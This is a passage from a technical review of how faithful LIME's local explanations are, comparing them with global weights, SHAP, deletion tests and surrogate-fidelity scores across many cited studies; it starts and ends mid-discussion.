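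Neither LIME nor the global methods get this help, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. However, the scores do not support ranking all seven methods by faithfulness.

Contributions seem to carry more information than the predicted class. In a second experiment, which used neither LIME nor any global method, Kenny and Keane tested DeepLIFT on image networks. Mean agreement was 0.996 when they searched on contributions and 0.849 when they searched on neuron activations in a late layer. When a network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, the search on contributions retrieved three training images labelled 0 that looked like sixes. If contributions encoded only the class, any zeros would have matched equally well. However, the researchers selected this example, and they say that finding the best weights is a different aim from finding cases that help a user.

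A fairer test of LIME would compute a LIME explanation for every stored case too, and compare the signed coefficients as COLE compares contributions. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since Connect-4 has 67,557 cases and 5,000 samples for each would take 338 million runs of the network. Calculating contributions for the same cases took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

### Later results from the same group

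Kenny and Keane published follow-up experiments to the 2019 paper in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2021. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the group's work, reports that contribution-based weights have consistently retrieved good cases, for classification and regression and for both simple and deep networks. The overview gives no scores for LIME, so it strengthens the case for contribution-based weights but adds no evidence to the seven-dataset comparison of LIME with global weights.

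Keane and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a single case search can imitate a whole nonlinear network, which a linear surrogate such as LIME's cannot do. However, much of the imitation comes from the stored cases rather than the weights. Without weights, the search matched the networks' outputs on an average of 91% of test inputs, so weighting could raise average agreement by at most 9 percentage points.

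## Testing explanations against known answers and other baselines

A poor agreement score can come from the way a case search uses the weights, even if the weights are right. Other tests don't use a case search. In some, researchers explain models that they can read directly, so they know the correct explanation. In others, they remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the output changes. Most of these tests can show whether LIME finds important features, but few compare it with global weights.

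### LIME's own evaluation

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that classified 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative. They trained two kinds of model that people can read directly, decision trees and sparse logistic regressions. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, and in a sparse one most of the weights are zero. No model used more than ten words for any one review, so the researchers knew exactly which words mattered. Each explanation method then named ten words per review. LIME's recall, the share of the relevant words that it named, was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets.

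Recall ignores the order and sign of the weights. When a prediction depends on only four words, the explanation can also include six irrelevant words and still have perfect recall. For the logistic regressions, global weights could have done at least as well as LIME's local weights. The relevant words in a review are those with a nonzero weight in the model, and one linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds could recover these weights for all reviews at once. The trees are a better test of local weights because the relevant words depend on the branch. A rival method that removed one word at a time did badly on the trees because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

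The second test simulated a user who decides which predictions to trust. The researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction deserved trust if removing those features from the review didn't change it. The simulated user saw only the explanation, and trusted the prediction if removing the untrustworthy features didn't change the surrogate's prediction. The strongest baseline, Parzen windows, approximates the whole model with one smooth function and explains a prediction by that function's slope at the query. The table gives F1 scores, which are near 100 only if the user trusts most of the predictions that deserve it and few of the others.

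| Model | LIME, books | Parzen, books | LIME, DVDs | Parzen, DVDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6 | 84.0 | 96.6 | 87.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.5 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 81.7 |
| Random forest | 96.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 94.2 |
| Support vector machine | 96.7 | 92.3 | 95.6 | 87.3 |

LIME won all eight comparisons, by 7 points on average. Explanations made of random words scored only 14 to 15, but the user judged them by a stricter rule, rejecting any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. Ten random words include at least one untrustworthy word about 94% of the time, so the rule alone kept their scores low.

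This is evidence in LIME's favour but not a comparison with global weights, because both methods produce local weights. Parzen windows use one approximation for the whole model, but the slope of that approximation differs from review to review. The result suggests that a surrogate fitted near the query describes the model there better than the slope of a surrogate fitted everywhere. The test design also favoured LIME, since both LIME and the test delete words, while a slope describes a very small change. Two of LIME's three largest leads were on the logistic regressions, where good global weights would have been hard to beat, so those leads reflect Parzen windows' poor approximation more than a weakness of global weights.

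### Reference contributions from transparent models

Recall measures only which features an explanation includes. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) also checks their order. In a logistic regression, each feature adds its weight times its value to the log-odds. In naive Bayes, another simple classifier, the log-odds are also a sum of one term per feature, so each feature's exact contribution is known in both models. The researchers trained both kinds of model on 20 tabular datasets, ran LIME and SHAP on the log-odds, and computed the rank correlation between each explanation and the exact contributions. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

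They also tested local permutation importance, which replaces one feature of the query with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. The table gives the mean correlations for three common ways of rescaling the columns before training.

| Model | Scaling | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | average at 0 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression | minimum at 0 | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
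| Logistic regression | robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes | average at 0 | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes | minimum at 0 | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes | robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

LIME's results are mediocre for models this simple, and for logistic regression with the first scaling they range from 0.05 on one dataset to 0.81 on another. With the same scaling but two other measures of similarity, LIME came first for both kinds of model.

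Rahnama and colleagues could not explain why scaling mattered so much for logistic regression and so little for naive Bayes, when it hardly affected either model's accuracy. The likely reason is that the reference explanation for logistic regression, weight times value, measures each contribution from zero, and rescaling moves zero from the column's average to its minimum. LIME and SHAP measure from close to the average in either case. The terms in naive Bayes do not depend on where zero lies, so its reference explanation stays the same. If this is right, much of LIME's fall from 0.497 to 0.150 came from the changed reference rather than a worse explanation.

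For a linear function, the exact SHAP value is weight × (value − average), which should match the reference when the average is zero. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, checked their own SHAP program against this formula on a logistic regression and found a correlation of 1.000. SHAP's low score of 0.396 probably comes from details of the set-up, such as the yes/no columns for categories, whose averages are not zero. The same details may have lowered LIME's score.

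The study did not include a global ranking as a baseline, although a logistic regression's weights already provide one. Suppose the rescaled features follow a bell curve and about two-thirds of the weights are within a factor of two of the typical weight. By a rough calculation, ranking the features by the size of their global weights, ignoring the query, would then give an average correlation of about 0.5 with the exact contributions, close to LIME's best score of 0.497 for logistic regression.

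LIME should do better than a global ranking when the relevant features change from query to query. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) generated four datasets with this property in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, and told every method how many features to select. LIME, explaining a large pretrained model for tables, had an average F1 of 0.71 for selecting the right features. A logistic regression, which has one set of coefficients for all queries, had 0.44. However, the logistic regression was a separate model trained on the same data, and on one dataset its predictions were right only 54% of the time. A global linear surrogate fitted to the pretrained model's outputs would have been a fairer baseline.

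A model doesn't necessarily use the features that generated the data. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes a random forest trained on three informative features and seven redundant ones. At low noise levels, LIME matched the forest's own ranking much better than it matched the three informative features, because the forest relied more on the redundant ones. If LIME had been scored only on the informative features, it would have lost points for describing the forest correctly.

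For images, whether LIME passes a faithfulness test can depend on how the image is divided into superpixels before LIME fits its model. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested LIME with three segmentation programs on image networks whose relevant pixels were known. LIME passed at both settings with SAM, the newest of the three programs, but failed at one of them with quickshift, LIME's default.

### Models that rank search results

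In *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström used several measures to compare explanations of LambdaMART, a model that combines hundreds of decision trees to rank search results. They explained the model's scores for 462 to 3,479 documents in each of three datasets, using LIME, SHAP, local permutation importance, two versions of LIME adapted to search, and random weights. No method was consistently the most faithful.

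One test compared each explanation with the number of times each feature appeared in the splits that a document passed through in the trees. LIME's rank correlation with these counts was 0.37, 0.26 and 0.52 on the three datasets. Random weights scored about zero, and local permutation importance scored 0.51 to 0.58. Counting splits is imperfect, because a feature can appear in many splits that barely change the output.

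On another measure, infidelity, LIME did worse than random weights on one dataset, with an error of 1.63 against 0.83. Infidelity depends on the size of the weights as well as their order, so an explanation can rank the features well and still have a large error if its weights are on the wrong scale.

Random weights ranked first for fidelity on two datasets, which surprised the researchers. The paper defines fidelity as the mean squared error between the model's output and the sum of weight times value, but treats larger values as better. A larger error normally means a worse match, so random weights should score high. Their ranking probably reflects the direction of the scale more than the quality of the explanations.

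Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, used a search model that passes each of 100 features through its own small neural network and adds up the results, so each feature's exact contribution is known. For 20 searches, they explained the documents that the model ranked second and tenth, and measured how much the top features in each explanation overlapped with the true ones. Standard LIME scored 1.92 to 1.98, depending on the document's rank and the number of samples. Random weights scored 1.85 to 1.95. A version that sampled by adding Gaussian noise to the query scored 2.21 to 2.44.

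This result looks very bad for LIME, though its settings may have contributed. The overlap score covers every list length from 1 to 100 features. If LIME kept only ten features, as it does by default, the order of the other 90 was arbitrary. That arbitrary order cannot fully explain the result, because a second measure that emphasizes the top of the list did not separate LIME from random weights either. The better version used different sampling, but it also skipped feature selection and fitted the surrogate to a yes/no label for whether the altered document would rank above a certain position. The experiment therefore shows that standard LIME can fail on an additive model, but it does not show which change fixed the problem.

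Neither study included a global ranking as a baseline. The researchers had already computed one for LambdaMART from the number of splits on each feature, but they used it only to describe the datasets.

### Global importances from XGBoost as the reference

Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, used global weights as the standard for judging LIME. They trained XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict flight delays from about 5.9 million records. They then used its global feature importances as weights in a case search, which predicts a flight's delay by averaging the delays of the three most similar flights. The case search was off by 5.82 minutes on average, compared with 9.22 for XGBoost, so the researchers used the case search as the benchmark.

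LIME's feature order was closer to the global weights than SHAP's. On a score where 1 means a perfect match, LIME got 0.88, while SHAP got 0.74 in one of the paper's tables and 0.81 in another. This closer match does not show that LIME is more faithful to the model, because a faithful local explanation should depart from the global order if features matter differently for different flights. Default LIME also averages over so much of the data that some resemblance is unsurprising.

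The benchmark also describes the wrong model, since LIME explained XGBoost and not the case search. When Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the benchmark to give separate contributions for each flight, LIME scored 0.82 and SHAP 0.81. On the 67,495 flights with the most accurate predictions, SHAP scored 0.82 and LIME 0.77. The researchers doubted whether their adjusted benchmark was valid and concluded that the results did not show that either method was valid.

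LIME's surrogate missed XGBoost's output by 8.62 minutes on average, while SHAP's error was a few millionths of a minute. SHAP's small error does not show that its feature attributions are correct, because they have to add up to the model's output even when they are wrong.

### Deletion tests

Most models have no readable weights to check an explanation against. A deletion test replaces the query's features with neutral values, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how fast the output changes. If the ranking is good, the first few deletions should change it substantially.

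The choice of neutral value can decide the result. In the house example from the beginning, area contributed more than bathrooms when measured from zero, but less when measured from the average house. A deletion test therefore favours an explanation that ranks area first if its neutral values are zeros, and one that ranks bathrooms first if they are averages. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods in such tests is highly sensitive to this choice.

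Balfaqih and Arief ran a deletion test in November 2026 on models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by surface. The data had 5,964 shipments and 47 features. They replaced each of the top five features with its average in six models, each trained 20 times, and measured the average change in the predicted probability.

| Ranking | Change with averages | Change with random values | Predictions reversed (averages) |
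|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 16.3 points | 17.9 points | 17.8% |
| SHAP | 18.3 points | 19.3 points | 22.5% |
| Random order | 4.7 points | 5.9 points | 5.2% |

Replacing deleted features with their averages produces unrealistic inputs, because 43 of the 47 features are yes/no columns. Deleting the "Nigeria" column, for example, sets it to one-eighth, a value that does not occur in the training data. The researchers therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data, and the gap remained. Random draws keep each yes/no column at yes or no, but they can still assign one shipment to two countries.

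The test shows that both methods find features the models depend on. But almost any sensible global ranking would beat a random order, since 38 of the 47 features are destination countries and 14 of those have fewer than 20 shipments. Balfaqih and Arief also compare a single SHAP ranking per trained model with the random orders, which suggests that they averaged the local weights before deleting any features. In that case, the test provides little evidence about the value of separate weights for each shipment.

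In October 2026, Eisenberg and colleagues used a different score on ten datasets, which measures how steadily the probability of the predicted class falls as more features are removed. LIME scored 0.449 and KernelSHAP 0.384 when explaining the same model. A method called REAL-X scored highest, at 0.534, but came last when the researchers checked whether another classifier could reproduce the model's predictions from the selected features. LIME scored 0.813 on that check and REAL-X 0.500. A method can evidently do well on one measure without finding the features that determine the prediction.

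Their own predictor adds a local linear correction to a global linear model. Removing the correction raised the deletion score from 0.530 to 0.610 but lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 76.1%. Each version explained its own predictions, so the comparison shows that a simpler model is easier to explain, not that global weights describe the complex model better.

Making the altered inputs more natural does not necessarily improve LIME's explanations. *Double Trouble* (2021) describes a version of LIME for text that uses the language model BERT to replace words with plausible alternatives instead of deleting them. This version's explanations matched the words that people had labelled as important slightly less well than ordinary LIME's did. However, the model may use different words from those people consider important.

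Retraining the model after each deletion also avoids strange inputs, but the result may not reflect what the original model relied on, as with importance scores based on retraining. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports this test for LIME and four other methods, after averaging their local weights into global rankings. On each of two datasets, the five scores were within 0.01 of each other on a baseline of about 0.4, so the averaged rankings picked features of about equal value.

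### How rare global baselines are

Random baselines have become fairly common and sometimes expose a failure. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), which covers ten datasets, SHAP scored below random weights on average in a test that adds features back instead of deleting them. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports more favourable results for LIME, whose faithfulness was 0.71 on California house prices and 0.31 on wine quality, measured by a rank correlation that is about zero for random weights.

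Global baselines are much rarer. None of the deletion tests above compares LIME with one fixed feature ranking for the same model. The closest is the earlier test on features inside a language model, which used SHAP rather than LIME. In that test, local weights lost their advantage in finding important features once the researchers compared only active features. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, finds no standard practice for evaluating them and notes that many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. Such comparisons can show that a variant improves on LIME, but not that either is worth the extra computation over a global ranking.

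The missing experiment would be easy to run. For each query, a researcher would delete features in LIME's order, in a fixed global order, and in order of global weight times the distance of the feature's value from its average. The third order, like LIME's, changes from query to query.

### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation can be faithful without helping anyone. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured whether explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They tested LIME and four other methods on text and tabular data, in experiments designed to isolate the effect of the explanation. LIME improved people's predictions for tabular data, but the study found few other clear benefits, and people's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped them. None of the five methods was a set of global weights, so the study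 does not show whether LIME helps more than global weights would.

Local weights can also make people's predictions worse. In Adhikari, Tax and colleagues' *LEAFAGE* (2019), 86 people predicted whether a model would give a house a high or low value. They scored 8.40 on average without an explanation and 7.20 with a chart of local feature importances. With similar houses as the explanation, they scored 8.83, which was not significantly different from the score without an explanation. The weights came from a local surrogate other than LIME, and the chart showed their absolute values, so participants could see that living area mattered but not whether more of it raised or lowered the prediction. They still rated the model as more transparent with the chart than without an explanation.

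*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) is one of the few human studies to include global weights. None of its explanations helped people predict the outputs of a linear model or a BERT-based text classifier. Participants also edited texts to lower the model's confidence in its prediction. For the BERT classifier, global lists of influential words and coefficients from a linear surrogate helped them do this, even when no explanation was available during the test. The task suits global weights because knowing which words generally affect the model helps people edit new texts. It does not test whether people understand why the model classified a particular text as it did.

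## Checking how closely the surrogate matches the model

Deletion tests need many queries and a good baseline. Someone with a single LIME explanation can more simply compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's. A close match does not prove that the weights are faithful, because surrogates with opposite weights can match the model equally well, as the example of rooms and floor areas showed. A poor match is a reason to find out what went wrong before relying on the weights. The check has four steps.

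1. Choose the inputs that the explanation is meant to cover.
2. Draw fresh inputs of that kind, which played no part in the fit, and run the model and the surrogate on them.
3. Measure the error on those inputs and at the query itself.
4. Compare the error with that of a simple reference, such as a constant.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that researchers sometimes leave out the first step. Without it, nobody can tell whether a local surrogate also applies to another input. Which inputs the surrogate should be accurate for depends on its purpose. A refused borrower who plans to pay off a debt needs a surrogate that is accurate for the same application with less debt. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats similar people needs one that is accurate for real applicants.

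*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 synthetic samples within a fixed radius and calculates the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's outputs. For a classifier, an error of 0.1 means the surrogate's output typically differs from the model's probability by about 10 percentage points.

### The score that LIME computes

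LIME's code calculates a score of its own. A copy of its fitting function, *def explain_instance_with_data()*, shows that the score uses the same perturbed samples and proximity weights as the fit. It is a weighted R²:

R² = 1 − [ Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² ] / [ Σ π(z) × (f(z) − f̄)² ]

f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. The numerator is the loss L from the fit, and the denominator is the loss of a surrogate that returns f̄ for every input. According to scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, the score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that always returns f̄, and negative for anything worse.

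In the two-feature fit worked by hand, the model's outputs are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and their weighted average is 0.622. Predicting that average for every point gives a loss of 0.17389, while the surrogate's loss is 0.00444, so R² is 1 − 0.00444/0.17389 = 0.974.

That high score is weak evidence that the surrogate matches the model, because a formula with three adjustable numbers was fitted to only four points. With equal weights, four outputs of pure noise would give an average R² of about 0.67. The problem nearly disappears at LIME's default of 5,000 samples, where ten features fitted to noise would score about 0.002 on average. With 50 samples, they would score about 0.20.

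R² is also insensitive to the error at the query. In the same example, the fit with equal weights missed the model's output at the query by 0.05, while the fit with proximity weights missed it by 0.022. Yet the R² of the fit with equal weights, calculated with those weights, is 0.967, only slightly lower than that of the fit with proximity weights.

The score (R²) can be low even when the model doesn't curve at all. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the query x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 9, default LIME has an R² of only about 0.15. It replaces each feature with a yes/no feature for whether the value is in the same range as the query's, so it misses changes within a range and treats all the other ranges alike. With ranges turned off, R² is almost 1 for the same model.

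In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network with four hidden layers on each of eight datasets. LIME's linear surrogates had an average R² of 0.89 on diabetes data but 0.24 on handwritten digits, and the average was below 0.4 on four of the eight datasets. *Which LIME should I trust?* lists several possible causes of low fidelity, including unsuitable samples, an overly simple surrogate and inadequate features, but R² alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

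### Why a high score can hide a poor match near the query

Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, measure LIME's fidelity with the weighted R². They take a high value to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. That would follow only if enough of the samples were near the query.

In a table with ten columns and four ranges per column, only about one random sample in a million falls in the same range as the query in every column. A run of 5,000 samples will almost certainly include none, and the default proximity weights fall too slowly with distance to make up for this. The score therefore mostly measures how well the surrogate follows the model elsewhere in the data. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library for inspecting models, similarly warns that a high score may only mean that the generated samples are too easy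 and uniform.

By default, LIME's surrogate gives the same output for every input whose features fall in the same ranges as the query's, so within those ranges it can't match the model more closely than the best constant would. A user who wants to know how the model responds to small changes has to turn the ranges off.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, 2018) measured how LIME's fidelity changes with distance from the point being explained. They trained a random forest on a standard artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents and explained three of its predictions with default LIME. They then sampled new points uniformly within a circle around each explained point and compared the surrogate's predictions with the forest's. Agreement was clearly worse in small circles than in large ones. The three surrogates also had similar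 boundaries between the classes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points. LIME had approximated the boundary's overall shape instead of its local shape.

The researchers repeated the measurement on four real datasets. Within a small radius, default LIME's average agreement ranged from 0.64 on news data to 0.86 on cancer data, where 1 is perfect. On the crescents it was 0.89.

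*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) also reports that, for images, LIME's surrogate matched the model less well both at the query and close to it as the researchers widened the kernel. However, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that the surrogate can degenerate as the width approaches zero, so making the kernel as narrow as possible does not solve the problem.

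The surrogate's error has to be small on other inputs as well as at the query. A constant equal to the model's output at the query has no error there, but it gives every feature a weight of zero. SHAP explanations also have no error at the query, by design.

### Errors near and far from the query

Burger measured how much an average over the whole neighbourhood can conceal. The test used 2,000 points from the same kind of crescents and a neural network with two hidden layers. Burger picked 50 queries to which the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each query, Burger generated 3,000 samples by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates, then fitted a logistic regression to the network's predicted classes. Burger measured the error on another 4,500 samples.

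Burger also compared each surrogate with a reference, using a formula that weather forecasters use to judge forecasts:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's error) / (reference's error)

Both errors are average squared differences from the model's outputs on the same inputs. A skill of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the reference is better. R² is the special case in which the reference is the average output. Burger's reference was also a constant, the network's average probability over the samples used for the fit.

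| Distance from the query | Share of samples | Squared error | Skill relative to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The error near the query is twice the overall error. The overall error is an average of the three regions weighted by their shares of the samples, and only 4.3% of the samples are near the query, so the large error there hardly affects it. Someone who saw only the overall skill of 0.742 would think the surrogate was good. At the queries, it missed the network's probability by 0.19 on average, which is a lot when the true value is about 0.5.

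Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its classes left the error near the query at 0.109, so the information lost in the class labels did not cause that error.

The design made a large gap likely. All 50 queries lay on the boundary between the classes, where a network's output tends to change fastest. Far from the boundary, the output is often close to 0 or 1 and easy to match. The noise was also wide relative to the crescents, which together span about three units by one and a half. Burger used ordinary logistic regression instead of LIME, so the fit did not give more weight to samples near the query. The experiment shows that an overall score can hide a large local error, but not how often this happens with LIME.

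### LIME's sampling on census data

Burger's experiment on US census data used LIME's fitting procedure without grouping numeric features into ranges. A random forest predicted whether a person earned a high income from six features: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted surrogates to six different sets of 1,500 samples and tested them on the 50 most similar people in data held back from training.

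The five sets discussed earlier all came from the 150 training records closest to the query. The experiment's sixth set came from LIME's own sampler, which draws from the whole dataset.

| Samples | Squared error on similar people | Error at the query | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, resampled | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – |
| Real records, resampled again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8% |
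| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90% |

The last column shows how often the feature with the largest weight differed from the one in the first row. On similar people, the surrogate's root mean squared error was 13 percentage points with LIME's sampler and 8 with resampled records. The error was higher with LIME's sampler in all ten random splits of the data. With that sampler, the surrogate also returned impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1, for 18% of the similar people, compared with 3.6% when the samples were real records.

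Shuffling the columns, which hardly changed the error on similar people, slightly reduced the error at the query.

Nobody knows which feature should have come first, so the 90% figure can't be read as LIME's error rate. Sampling from the whole dataset and sampling from 150 similar people probe the model on different inputs, so the resulting surrogates can reasonably disagree. The comparison of errors also favours the resampled records, because the test used similar real people. That test is fair for an explanation meant for such people, but not for one meant for hypothetical changes.

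LIME's sampler differed from the others in several ways, including how widely it spread the samples and whether it kept the relationships between columns, so Burger does not attribute the larger error to any one difference. The study tests this on only one real dataset, and its ten splits reuse the same records. It also calculates skill only for the crescents, so it does not show whether LIME predicted better than a constant on the census data.

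### Impossible and unusual samples

Some perturbed samples describe impossible things, and others are merely rare. Burger measured the two separately. To measure the impossible ones, Burger added random noise to five numerical columns of real census records, including capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the results were physically impossible, mostly because they contained negative gains or losses. If a person's gains and losses are both zero, noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of samples.

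Preserving the correlations between columns did not help, as the rate was still 73%. Resampling real records produced no impossible values.

LIME's own sampler did much better on the six features used for the explanations, which did not include gains and losses. Only 0.2% of its samples were physically impossible, although another check found 4.5% outside the survey's limits on age and working hours. Nearly all the samples had fractional ages or hours, which is harmless for most purposes. LIME's default ranges would have prevented the impossible values because they keep sampled numbers within the range of the training data, though the sampler can still combine possible values in unlikely ways.

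Burger looked for unusual combinations by measuring how far each sample was from its nearest real records. This check flagged 36% of LIME's samples, 10% of real people held back for this purpose, and 4% of resampled records.

Strong correlations between features make the problem worse. In a breast-cancer dataset, the average radius and perimeter of the cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Adding independent noise to both produced unusual pairs 66% of the time, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both kinds of noise produced unusual pairs about 7% of the time.

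It is unclear how much unusual samples harm an explanation. Shuffling columns barely changed the error, but it also hardly made the samples less realistic, because Burger shuffled values only among similar people. The check flagged 4.8% of the shuffled samples, compared with 4.2% before shuffling. LIME's sampler produced far more unusual samples and a larger error, but it also spread the samples more widely, so either the unusual samples or the wider spread could have caused the larger error.

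### Using a global surrogate as the reference

A positive skill relative to a constant shows that the surrogate has learned something about the model. It does not show that local fitting helped, because a single linear formula for all inputs would usually beat a constant too. To test that, the reference in the skill formula should be a global surrogate:

skill of local fitting = 1 − (local surrogate's error) / (global surrogate's error)

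The invented numbers below show why the choice of reference matters. They are squared errors for two imaginary models on fresh inputs around one query.

| | Constant | Global surrogate | LIME | LIME's skill relative to the constant | LIME's skill relative to the global surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Model B | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

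LIME looks equally good for both models when compared with a constant prediction. But for model A, a global surrogate describes the area around the query better than LIME does, so a user could skip LIME. For model B, LIME's error is 60% lower than the global surrogate's.

The test needs little extra computation because a researcher would fit the global surrogate once, to the model's outputs for the training data, and reuse it for every query. Both surrogates should use the same number of features. If LIME keeps ten and the global surrogate uses fifty, the result mixes the effect of local fitting with the effect of leaving features out.

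A local surrogate has its own intercept, so it can match the general level of the model's outputs near the query even when its weights, the only part people read, are wrong. Shifting both surrogates up or down to equal the model's output at the query would remove this advantage, so the remaining errors would reflect the weights.

An average over all queries is not enough, because the ratio becomes extreme wherever the global surrogate is almost exact. It would be safer to also report the share of queries with positive skill, broken down by group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global ones on four datasets, and found that fidelity varied significantly between groups of people. A good average can therefore mislead someone who relies on an explanation for a member of a group that the surrogate fits badly.

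### Existing comparisons with a global surrogate

At least one study, *SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022), has made part of this comparison. It mainly tests its own method, which fits local linear surrogates for all the data at once, but it also runs LIME on four models and includes one global linear surrogate for each. The table shows the mean squared error at the queries. The errors for spam and Higgs are on the log-odds scale, so they can't be compared with those in the other rows.

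| Dataset | Global surrogate | LIME with ranges | LIME without ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Air quality | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Spam | 3.10 | 3.08 | 9.56 |
| Higgs particle collisions | 1.19 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

With ranges, LIME was clearly better than the global surrogate on one dataset, about equal on another and much worse on the other two. Its skill relative to the global surrogate was about 0.29 on the Higgs data and −1.4 on the house prices. Without ranges, it was no better on any of the four datasets. LIME also took about two and a half hours to explain 1,000 Higgs predictions, while fitting the global surrogate took a fraction of a second.

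Björklund and colleagues point out that nothing in LIME's procedure makes the surrogate match the model at the query. Their local surrogates had errors of only 0.21 on the spam data and 0.05 on the Higgs data, so a linear formula can match these models at the query. However, the errors are low partly because their method gives the query the largest weight in the fit.

These results count against LIME as a way to reproduce predictions, but they are weaker evidence about its weights. The error at a single point depends on the intercept as much as on the weights, and default LIME has such an error even when the model is linear. LIME may also have been at a disadvantage if it kept its default of ten features, since the datasets have 11 to 57 features.

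Seppäläinen and colleagues came closer to testing surrogates on new inputs. They generated large sets of local explanations with several methods, including LIME, then predicted the model's output for each new input with the local surrogate of the most similar training input. On the census data, where the model was a neural network, a single global linear surrogate had a lower average error on new inputs than the full sets of local surrogates. On the training inputs, the local surrogates had the lower average error. They also came within a set tolerance of the model's output more often than the global surrogate, which did so for only about 60% of those inputs.

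## Choosing the neighbourhood and the form of the surrogate

A LIME surrogate can do worse than a global one because its neighbourhood is too wide, or because a linear formula cannot approximate the model even near the query. Researchers have tried to improve LIME by changing where the samples come from and by replacing the linear formula with something more flexible.

### How local the default settings are

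For a table with d columns, two rows of ones and zeros can be at most √d apart, so LIME's default kernel width of 0.75√d is 75% of the greatest possible distance, as Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, point out. If a sample falls outside the query's range on m of the d features, the formula in *lime tabular* gives it a weight of

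exp(−m / (2 × 0.75² × d)) = exp(−0.889 × m/d)

A sample's weight depends only on the share of features on which it differs from the instance being explained. A sample that differs on every feature gets a weight of exp(−0.889) = 0.41, as noted earlier. With four ranges per column, a typical sample differs on three quarters of the features and gets exp(−0.667) = 0.51. These weights follow from the formula, though neither the code nor its documentation lists them.

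Weights this similar give little extra influence to samples that resemble the query. In a table with ten columns, proximity weighting raises the average share of features in the query's range only from 25% to 26.7%. The average rises to 34% in a table with two columns and to 25.8% in one with twenty.

Suppose the effect of floor area on a predicted price depends on the number of bathrooms. LIME's coefficient for area averages over artificial houses, and with ten columns, only 26.7% of their weight belongs to houses in the query's range for bathrooms. The figure would be 25% if LIME ignored the query's bathrooms. Default LIME on a dataset with many columns therefore comes close to the extreme described earlier, in which one small table of coefficients could replace every explanation of the model. Such a table contains more information than a single global weight per feature, but it still leaves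 out effects specific to the query's combination of values.

Turning the ranges off does not solve the problem, because with ten columns the weighting then moves the centre of the samples only 15% of the way from the column averages to the query. The option `sample_around_instance` centres the samples on the query but leaves the spread at one standard deviation per column, so a typical sample in ten columns is still about 3.2 standard deviations from the query.

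### A narrower kernel

A smaller kernel width is the remedy, but it leaves fewer useful samples. The table shows this trade-off for ten columns with the default ranges. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as LIME's 5,000, excluding the query itself.

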